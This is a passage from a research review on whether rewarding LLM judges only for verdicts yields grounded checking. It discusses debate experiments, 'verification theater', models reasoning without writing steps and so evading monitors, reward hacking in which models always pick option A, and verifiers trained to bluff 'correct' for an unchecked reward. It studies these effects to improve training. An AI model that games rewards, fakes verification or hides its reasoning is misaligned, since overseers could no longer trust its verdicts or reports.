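Neither figure should be taken at face value. Naming the symptom is easy, because most faulty programs produce incorrect output. The figures for fault type may be too harsh. In one example, a function that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model pointed to that condition but described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value, so its answer counted as a mismatch, even though a programmer could have repaired the function from that explanation.

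Some explanations contradicted the verdict. In 93% of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, it rejected a program and then argued that the program was fine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the reverse in 88% of its 147 contradictions, accepting a program and then describing faults in it. A model may sometimes work out the right answer while explaining, after giving its verdict. All the models except Claude 4.5 Sonnet date from early 2025 or before.

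### Real checking and the appearance of checking

The debate experiments of Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, come closest to sorting correct verdicts by how the judge reached them. A weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming problems and to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on grids. In some conditions the judge also read the stronger model's defence of its answer, or the objections of a critic. Claude Opus then reviewed the judges' texts and sorted their reasoning into four kinds:

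- In verification, the judge does work of its own, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample.
- In a shortcut, it relies on what the other models said, or gives a verdict with no work shown.
- In frame inheritance, it accepts the answer's own account of the problem and checks only against that.
- In rationalisation, it constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

Three of the five judges verified in at least 78% of their correct verdicts, whatever they had read. The other two verified much less often once a critic had spoken, though this had little effect on the accuracy of one of them, gpt-oss-20B.

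| What the judge read | Correct verdicts that involved verification | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 67% | 16.7% |
| The answer and its author's defence | 82% | 18.1% |
| The answer and a critic's opening statement | 16% | 18.0% |
| A full debate | 31% | 16.9% |

The share of correct verdicts that involved real checking varied by a factor of five, while the error rate varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points. The critic was about as accurate as the judge, so the judge could stop checking and trust the critic without making more mistakes. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this change, but the judge would make more mistakes as soon as the critic got worse.

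For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the reviewer marked 30% to 75% of correct rejections as "lucky", depending on the condition, because the judge had done no work that would justify them. Across all the judges, 67% to 100% of wrong rejections involved rationalisation, so a long argument for a rejection is not a sign that the judge has found a real fault.

One example shows how a rationale can imitate checking. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program declared the task impossible only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, produced a table with a tick beside every item, and accepted the program. The reviewer called this "verification theater". After a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest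 tree gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

The percentages are rough because a single AI reviewer produced them, no human has checked its work, and the samples for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B had only 51 to 89 verdicts per condition. The reviewer also saw only what the judge had written, so if a judge had checked an answer without writing down the steps, the reviewer would have recorded a shortcut.

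### Reasoning that models don't write down

It is becoming a serious possibility that a judge checks an answer without writing the check down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

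One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives estimates for mathematics. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.

These figures are for solving problems rather than judging solutions, but a model that can solve such a problem silently can probably check many solutions silently too. If so, low causal importance could mean either that the judge used a shortcut or that it worked through the whole solution before writing its first word. A step missing from the rationale would no longer suggest that the judge had skipped it.

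Planted-error tests avoid this ambiguity because they depend only on the verdict. But they show only whether the judge noticed the error, not how.

### Whether a grounded verdict needs a true account of its cause

One can argue that a verdict can be grounded even if the stated reasons didn't produce it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* describes a bar that uses subliminal messages to tell its customers that it sells hot pretzels. The customers come to believe this without being aware of the messages. If a customer responds reliably to such messages, we might plausibly say that the customer knows the bar sells pretzels, even though they would have to invent a reason if asked for one. Likewise, a verifier that rejects a solution because of a sign error but complains about the notation has still given a grounded verdict. Requiring a true rationale would also mean that no scalar reward model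 gives grounded verdicts, since these models don't write rationales.

Keith Lehrer's 1971 case of the superstitious lawyer suggests, conversely, that good reasons might count even when something else caused the belief. A lawyer believes that a client is innocent because of a tarot reading. This belief leads the lawyer to review the evidence and find a complicated but sound argument for the client's innocence. Feelings about the crime are so strong that the argument alone would never have persuaded the lawyer, who still believes only because of the cards. Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows that the client is innocent. Defenders of causal accounts generally disagree.

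A verifier resembles the lawyer if it rejects a solution because the problem is hard, then finds a real fault while writing its rationale. Its verdict is still lucky, because it would also have rejected a correct solution. But the rationale is useful, because a user who confirms the fault knows that the solution is wrong, whatever led the verifier to reject it.

An acceptance rarely offers anything so easy to confirm. "Every step follows" is only as reliable as the checking behind it, and a user can confirm it only by repeating all the work. It therefore matters more for acceptances than for rejections that the checks in the rationale produced the verdict.

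The case for requiring a judge to give its actual reasons is mostly practical. People use a rationale to correct the judge, appeal its verdict or improve the answer. If a verifier rejects a solution because of a sign error but gives the notation as its reason, the solution's author will tidy the notation and the verifier will reject the solution again. A developer who reads many such rationales will also train the verifier to fix a weakness it doesn't have.

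Both sides seem partly right. A verdict can be grounded without a true rationale, but then the evidence that it is grounded has to come from something other than the rationale. When a judge rejects a solution, the tester can repair the solution, as in a sensitivity test, but fix only the fault that the judge named. If the judge then accepts the solution, that fault was probably its reason for the rejection.

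## Does rewarding only the verdict favour ungrounded judging?

Repairing a fault that a judge named can show whether one rejection was grounded, but not whether outcome rewards tend to produce grounded judges. There is a simple argument that they need not:

1. An outcome reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label.
2. Ungrounded routes to a correct verdict exist, such as guesses and shortcuts, and judges already use them early in training.
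3. On the training cases, some of these routes earn nearly as much reward as real checking.
4. They are easier to learn than real checking.
5. Training therefore need not select grounded judging.

The first premise is true by definition. The second is hard to deny when there are only two verdicts, because even a judge that flips a coin earns the reward half the time.

A judge's starting habits matter because reinforcement learning reinforces what the judge already does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO as a competition between recurring ways of answering a question. In their model, training cannot create a way of answering that is never used at the start. A judge that never recomputes any line of a solution, for example, can never be rewarded for doing so. The model also predicts that when several ways of answering earn the same reward, the one most common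 at the start eventually crowds out the others. A shortcut that is as accurate as real checking on the training cases, and more common at first, would therefore replace it.

Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and they hold for some training sets and models but not for others.

### When every label is true and a shortcut always works

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options and used GRPO to train ten models on them. The right answer was always option A in training, so every label was correct, but a model could earn the full reward by choosing A without reading the question. They then tested the models on 135 problems with the right answer in a random position.

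Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 99% of the time and got 26% of the problems right, which is about chance. It got 67% right when the training answers were shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. They may have already been solving nearly all of them, leaving training little to reinforce.

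The design favoured the shortcut, because in the first stage of training the models wrote only a letter and no reasoning. Still, the result supports the argument's conclusion that a model can learn to ignore the question even when every reward is correct, although this doesn't always happen.

Some models kept reasoning correctly but chose A anyway, so their answers were not grounded in their reasoning. Mishra and colleagues counted the test problems on which a model's reasoning reached the right number but its chosen option was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share was 19% when measured by a simple comparison of numbers and 66% when GPT-4.1-mini graded the reasoning. The true share is uncertain, but both figures were far lower after training on shuffled answers.

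Developers can remove this shortcut by shuffling the options, as J1's developers did by showing each pair in both orders, but they can remove only the shortcuts they know about.

### Detecting the truth or predicting the label

Four years before J1, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described a similar problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. An added component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

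- The direct translator takes the AI's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people believe the truth, so they have the same training loss (the measure of error that training reduces). Their answers differ when a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so well that no viewer could tell. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

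A judge trained on human preferences can similarly learn either to detect which answer is better or to predict which answer the annotator preferred. Both strategies earn the same reward when the annotator is right, but predicting the annotator earns more when the annotator is wrong. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their reporters, of which only the human simulator reproduces people's errors.

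Training may not find the honest strategy, direct translation, before it finds human simulation. A direct translator seems simpler because it needs only something like a dictionary, while a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the dictionary could become longer than the model of a person if the AI represents the world very differently from people. They also consider penalising reporters that use a lot of computation or give inconsistent answers to related questions, and find a possible way for each method to fail.

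These worst-case arguments show that training could produce the human simulator, but not how likely this is. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. Premise 4 is uncertain for judges for the same reason. Substituting x = 17 into an equation may well be easier than predicting an annotator's taste, but predicting which of two essays an annotator will like may be easier than working out which is better.

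### Why sound reasoning should gain on average

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reply to the argument. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward over many attempts. Training can therefore favour sound reasoning even though nobody checks it.

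Their theorem formalises this for a model that makes many attempts at one question. A share q of the attempts use sound reasoning, which is accurate and complete. Sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability a, and unsound reasoning with probability b. The theorem assumes that a is greater than b, that the group of attempts is large enough for its averages to be stable, and that the rewards are not all equal.

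With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

m = qa + (1 − q)b

Subtracting this average from what each kind of reasoning earns gives

a − m = (1 − q)(a − b)

b − m = −q(a − b)

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(m(1 − m)). The average advantages are therefore

sound reasoning: (1 − q)(a − b) / √(m(1 − m))

unsound reasoning: −q(a − b) / √(m(1 − m))

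Since a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second is negative. On average, an update makes sound reasoning more likely and unsound reasoning less likely, so q rises.

The proof is valid, so the dispute is about whether a is greater than b. Wen and colleagues accept that it may not be. A model may have a bias that happens to lead to right answers, and training could then reinforce it. The experiment with option A is an extreme example, because choosing A always earned the reward in training, while a model that worked out the answer sometimes made mistakes.

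The proof also doesn't depend on what "sound" means. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" reasoning with "long" and "short" to explain why models write more as training goes on. By the same proof, training favours any feature that correlates with right answers, including a shortcut.

### The evidence for the theorem

To test their view, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The original model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew when only the answer had to be right, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead when the reasoning had to be right too. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the original model's training data ended, so it could not have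 remembered their answers.

They also repeated this kind of training and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. On the easier training questions, though, the model was soon right almost every time, while a substantial share of its right answers still contained flawed reasoning. This limits the theorem in practice, because a question the model always gets right no longer contributes to training, even if the reasoning is still flawed.

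No person could check so much reasoning, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model graded it. Wen and colleagues had it grade each piece of reasoning several times, tried stricter and looser ways of combining the grades, and checked some of the hardest problems by hand. But the grader is itself a verifier, so it may have the weakness at issue here. If it tends to accept reasoning that looks orderly, and training makes reasoning more orderly, the measured improvement will be too large. The trained model kept its lead under the strictest rule, which required every grade to be positive. Random grading errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a consistent bias is still possible.

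The evidence also came from only a few models and mainly from mathematics. On a benchmark with many physics problems, the trained model did no better than the untrained one.

### Why the theorem helps judges less

A judge's verdict is much easier to guess than an AIME answer, so b is larger. Suppose 30% of attempts use sound reasoning, which is right 90% of the time. Unsound reasoning might be right 5% of the time when the answer could be almost anything, and 55% when it is yes or no. The table applies the theorem to these invented figures.

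| | Open answer (b = 0.05) | Yes or no (b = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.305 | 0.655 |
| Average advantage of sound reasoning | +1.29 | +0.52 |
| Average advantage of unsound reasoning | −0.55 | −0.22 |
| Share of right answers from unsound reasoning | 11% | 59% |

Sound reasoning gains in both cases, but its advantage is about two and a half times smaller when the answer is yes or no. In that case, most rewarded judgments are unsound, and each gets the same advantage, +0.73, as a rewarded sound judgment. Unsound reasoning declines relative to sound reasoning only because it earns the reward less often.

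The choice of training cases can change b. If the longer answer is better in 80% of the training pairs, always choosing the longer one is right 80% of the time. A developer can lower this to 50% by balancing the data so that the longer answer is better in half of the pairs.

### Wrong labels

Judges learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, and the effect depends on what kind of mistakes they contain. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong at random. On a mislabelled case, every reward of 1 becomes 0 and every 0 becomes 1, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If A is the advantage of sound reasoning with correct labels, its average over all cases is

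(1 − e)A − eA = (1 − 2e)A

With 10% of labels wrong, the advantage of 0.52 in the example falls to 0.41. With 25% wrong it falls to 0.26, and with 50% wrong it disappears.

This matches the more general result of Rad and colleagues, who let right answers lose the reward at one rate and wrong answers gain it at another. In their model, the advantage of right answers is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. As long as this number is positive, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends. The researchers tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when the number was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

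Mistakes that follow a pattern can be worse than random ones. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 60 of 100 pairs. One judge checks the answers and is right 90% of the time, and another always picks the longer one. The table shows how often each would match the labels.

| Labels | Judge that checks | Judge that picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 60% |
| 20% wrong at random | 74% | 56% |
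| 20% wrong, always in favour of the longer answer | 74% | 80% |

The checking judge loses the same amount either way. But if the annotators' mistakes all favour the longer answer, the judge that only looks at length earns more reward. More training on such labels would make the judge worse. Rad and colleagues warn that AI-produced labels can contain such systematic biases.

### What averaging hides

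The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group with one success rate, but a judge may have several unsound methods, some of which are right much more often than others. Suppose it checks properly in 30% of its judgments, guesses in 50%, and uses a shortcut in 20%. Proper checking is right 80% of the time, guessing 50%, and the shortcut 85%.

The average accuracy is 66%. Guessing and the shortcut together are right 60% of the time, so the theorem's condition holds and proper checking's share grows. But the shortcut's share grows faster in proportion to its size, because its accuracy is 19 percentage points above the average, compared with 14 for proper checking.

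The next table shows how the shares change as training continues. It uses the simplest equation for natural selection, which Rad and colleagues compare to GRPO. Each share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to that route's accuracy minus the current average accuracy. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Proper checking | Guessing | Shortcut | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 66% |
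| 4 | 43% | 22% | 35% | 75% |
| 8 | 47% | 7% | 46% | 80% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 83% |
| 50 | 11% | 0% | 89% | 84% |

Proper checking gains as long as the average is below 80%, mostly at the expense of guessing. Once the average passes 80%, proper checking earns less than average and starts to decline. Accuracy rises throughout, so it gives no sign of this decline. (The full model by Rad and colleagues also helps routes that are already common. That would delay the shortcut here, but it would still win in the end.)

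Wen and colleagues expect unsound reasoning to become less successful as training proceeds, which would increase the advantage of sound reasoning. In this example, though, training removes the guesses first, so the success rate of the remaining unsound judgments rises from 60% to 85%, and the theorem's condition stops holding.

The example depends on the shortcut being more accurate than proper checking. If the shortcut were right only 75% of the time, proper checking would earn more reward. Outcome rewards therefore favour ungrounded judging mainly where checking is hard and the judge often gets it wrong, or where the labels share the shortcut's bias.

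### Evidence from models that solve problems

Researchers have compared outcome rewards with other training methods more often for models that solve problems than for judges. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school mathematics and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned by imitating human solutions, and another trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the right final answer.

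The two versions gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time for imitation and 23.5% for outcome training. But when the answer was right, the reasoning contained a mistake in 11.4% of cases for imitation and 19.8% for outcome training. In one example, the model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right total.

This difference doesn't show that outcome training damages reasoning, because the second version had seen only five human solutions. When Uesato and colleagues added outcome training to the model that had learned by imitation, reasoning errors rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that could be due to chance. The annotators also often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The experiment is better evidence that outcome training can leave bad reasoning in place than that it makes reasoning worse.

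The same experiments also produced contrary evidence from a verifier. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict, after each step of a solution, whether the final answer would be right, using labels that recorded only outcomes. Yet its predictions agreed more often with human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct (85%) than with the outcome labels (77%). An early step can't reveal a later mistake, which might explain part of the difference, but the result was similar when the researchers looked only at the last step.

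Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the verifier to learn than working out the answer. If so, grounded judging was easier to learn, and premise 4 was false in this case. They warn against generalising, because wrong steps in mathematics rarely lead to right answers and so leave little room for shortcuts. The verifier also learned by predicting labels, not by reinforcement learning, and wrote no rationale.

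A more recent comparison shows how a model can be right without a sound derivation. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on outcomes and examined its right answers with unsound reasoning. They sorted the faults into six kinds:

- generalising from a few cases without a proof;
- making a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for |x|;
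- dividing or transforming an expression without checking that this is allowed;
- assuming something unproved that happens to be true, such as that a triangle is equilateral;
- getting the right number by coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4;
- taking a "miracle step", in which the right result suddenly appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from remembered answers. They made the model answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they call the link correlational.

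Stronger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning, this happened in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because the researchers chose questions likely to cause the problem.

Mang and colleagues then trained the small model with a reward from a judge that graded each whole solution against a rubric for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71% compared with outcome training, from 175 to 50. The share of AIME problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and graded the final results, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy that grader. However, human checks found that Gemini didn't favour the new model's solutions.

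The comparison shows that a reward for reasoning can remove faults that an outcome reward leaves in place. It doesn't show that outcome training caused those faults, since the untrained model may also have had them. A judge can more easily be right without sound reasoning. A model needs some memory or partial understanding to pick the correct answer from a thousand possible AIME answers, but it can guess the correct one of two verdicts without either.

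### Paying for a verdict that nobody checks

Sometimes a developer can check one of a model's two possible verdicts but not the other. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when rewards in this situation teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a verifier reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the verifier gets a fixed reward b for answering "correct", without any check.

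When the function is buggy, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a failing input earns r if the verifier finds one, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. Suppose k of the n judgments in a group are bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, which gives these average advantages:

"correct": ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

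"buggy": (k/n) × (pr − b)

Training favours looking for the bug only if the chance of finding a valid failing input, multiplied by the reward for finding one, is greater than the reward for answering "correct". One of the models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts, and answering "correct" earned a reward of 0.3. The reward for a valid input therefore had to be above about 0.41 for honest checking to earn more on average than bluffing.

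The table shows how that model did after training with different rewards. Before this training, it correctly identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones.

| Reward for a valid failing input | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3 | 93% | 45% |

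The model stopped reporting bugs altogether with the lowest reward, and called more than half of the correct programs buggy with the highest. Both extremes arise partly because training on one kind of program also changes the verdicts on the other. Early in training, learning from correct programs makes the model say "correct" more often, even about buggy ones. At a ratio of 1.25, the model went from reporting most bugs to reporting none within 30 steps, then partly recovered as this effect faded.

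Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven combinations of models and tasks, including logic puzzles and mathematics problems on which the model could say "I don't know". No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training raised the model's success rate p before the model stopped trying.

To confirm this, they compared the checked reward with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. On the logic puzzles, with a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the checked reward ended with 68% to 85% honest verdicts, while all four trained with the lottery ended at 1% or less. So the difference came from checking the model's evidence, rather than just rewarding the right kind of verdict.

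Ordinary judge training doesn't meet the condition for bluffing, because the label is available for both verdicts and wrongly answering "correct" earns no reward. The result applies when a developer relies on tests that miss bugs, or requires evidence for rejections but not for acceptances. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each result in the table comes from a single run.

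Bottman and Oblomkov also looked inside the models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. Before training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. After training, the probe still ranked the two kinds correctly in 92% to 99% of comparisons, although the models now gave nearly all the puzzles the same verdict. The models still had the information needed for a grounded verdict, but training with this reward had led them not to use it.

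## Experiments on judges of preferred responses

Researchers can test how an outcome reward affects a judge's reasons by training the same judge twice, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also depends on the reasons. In February 2026, teams at two Chinese AI companies, Alibaba and StepFun, published experiments of this kind on judges that choose the better of two answers. Both teams scored a judge's reasons by comparing them with reference reasons for the same choice. The reference reasons came partly from people and partly from another AI model.

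### Matching a judge's reasons with human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of answer pairs for which expert annotators gave a preference and their reasons. For 1,000 of these pairs, GPT-5 split the reasons into separate points, each about one specific fault. Each pair has three to seven points, 4.4 on average.

The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Another model, the grader, compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a single broad remark can't match several. Let S be the highest total score that any such pairing allows, and H the number of human points. Over N answer pairs,

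rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ Sₖ/Hₖ, summed over k = 1 to N

If there are three human points and the judge fully matches one and half matches another, that pair contributes 1.5/3 = 0.5. The measure is the share of human points the judge found. It doesn't depend on whether the judge's other reasons are true. However, every model had to give the same number of reasons in the tests, so none could raise its score by listing more.

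In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred answer B and made four points. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3's explanation included three of the four points, including B's omission. o3-mini's explanation included none of them and listed as strengths B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

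o3-mini's verdict looks like a case of lucky correctness, because B could have had the same heading and emoji if its advertisements had been too long. Over all the pairs, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4.

The scores hardly depended on which of two models did the grading. The judges also ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative writing labeled by different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

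Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's failing "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term originally meant a kind of strategic deception. In the work they cite for it, by Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Carlsmith (2023), a deceptively aligned model has its own goals and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. To do this, the model has to understand that it is in training and plan ahead. Praising emoji isn't evidence of such a plan, and the experiments didn't test for one.

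### What each reward did to the reasons

For the training experiments, Wang and colleagues used GRPO on two open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version of each judge received the ordinary outcome reward. For the other version, they multiplied the outcome reward by a score for the reasons:

reward = outcome reward × average precision

average precision = (sum of Pₖ over the positions k of the matched reasons) / H

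Pₖ is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human point. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first and third reasons match. Its average precision is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If its third and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/3 + 2/5)/4 = 0.18, so the judge scores higher by putting its best reasons first. A wrong verdict scores zero, however good the reasons are.

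The team also tried rewarding only the reasons. This failed because the reward did not depend on the verdict, and the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

| Measure | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 18% | 62% | Under 0.1% |

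The outcome reward made the judge's reasons less like the annotators'. The judge replaced specific evidence with complaints that didn't locate the fault, such as "the code has a logical error", and with general remarks that one answer was more detailed. Both versions earned almost the same outcome reward throughout training, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have seen little difference. Wang and colleagues argue that the judge stops checking carefully and relies on easier cues because careful checking has little effect on the outcome reward.

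The other explanation is that the judge still noticed the differences but stopped reporting them in the form that the grader counted. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only faults when splitting the human reasons, so praise for the better answer rarely matches anything. In one example, the annotators found three faults in a list of moves for a video-game character: a wrong name for the setting, inconsistent formatting and a missing section. The outcome-trained judge scored zero, even though it had pointed out two real spelling mistakes in that answer and praised the other answer for including all the required sections.

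One-sided praise nearly disappears in the table's last column, which is unsurprising because praise earned almost nothing under that reward. But the rise from 18% to 62% can't have the same cause, because the outcome reward didn't use the list of faults. That rise is the study's clearest evidence that training on verdicts alone changes what a judge writes. The fall in consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 is smaller and partly reflects the scoring method.

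The judges with the combined reward were also more accurate on other benchmarks. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 86.7% for the 14B judge and from 84.9% to 87.1% for the 30B judge. The gains were larger on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and code, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14B judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the 30B judge.

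Wang and colleagues then used each 30B judge to train a policy and tested the policies on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which AI models compare answers to demanding requests. The policy's score for creative writing was 41.1% before this training, 62.0% after training with the outcome-trained judge and 69.1% after training with the other judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%. The confidence intervals for the two trained policies overlap on the hard prompts, so only their difference in creative writing is clear.

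### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a StepFun study, starts by comparing two judges, Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, which had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks. Each judge was used to train a copy of the same policy. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the reward rose steadily in both cases. RRM-32B, introduced in *Reward Reasoning Model*, had been trained with rewards for its verdicts only.

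Lai and colleagues suspected that the two judges differed in their reasons, so they compared each rationale with a reference rationale. A grader picked out the decisive points in the reference, checked whether the judge's rationale explicitly named them, and then accepted or rejected the rationale. For example, one user had frozen during a presentation and wanted comfort. If the reference said that answer A was better because it showed empathy, the grader would reject the rationale of a judge that preferred A for its bulleted list.

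From these decisions they defined two measures:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a rejected rationale / all right verdicts

fidelity score = right verdicts with an accepted rationale / all verdicts

The fidelity score is therefore accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). On HelpSteer3, spurious correctness was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues then trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. They trained one version of each with the outcome reward and another with a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and a grader accepted the rationale, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results on HelpSteer3. Its last column gives the average score over eight benchmarks of a Qwen3-8B policy they trained with that judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

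| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before judge training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, outcome and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B before judge training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, outcome and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

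Outcome training raised the 14B judge's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, but the share of its verdicts that were right and had an accepted rationale fell by 4.4 points. The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks, with spurious correctness rising from 20.1% to 29.0% on RewardBench 2 and from 36.9% to 45.7% on PPE Preference, where the labels are ordinary users' choices.

The 8B judge's spurious correctness hardly changed, falling by about one point on HelpSteer3 and rising by one or two on the others. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose enough, from 82.7% to 89.2%, to raise its fidelity score too. Outcome training therefore doesn't always make a judge's reasons worse, and the study doesn't explain why the results differ between the two model sizes.

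Stronger models generally had lower spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, asking a model to reason at length before judging lowered spurious correctness for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model, but raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 24.9% to 29.5%. Results from judges with 8 or 14 billion parameters may therefore not apply to the much larger judges that some developers now train.

### The policies trained with each judge

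The policy did no better on average with the outcome-trained judges than with the same judges before training. It scored 0.5 points lower with the 8B judge and 0.3 points higher with the 14B judge, differences that could easily be due to chance. With the judges trained on the combined reward, it scored 1.6 and 2.6 points higher than with the untrained judges.

Much of that gain came from two tests of general conversation, WildBench and Arena-Hard v2, where AI models grade the answers. Leaving those two out and averaging the other six gives a different picture:

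| Judge used for training | Policy's score, 8B judge | Policy's score, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| Outcome reward | 53.9 | 55.1 |
| Outcome and reasons | 54.8 | 56.8 |

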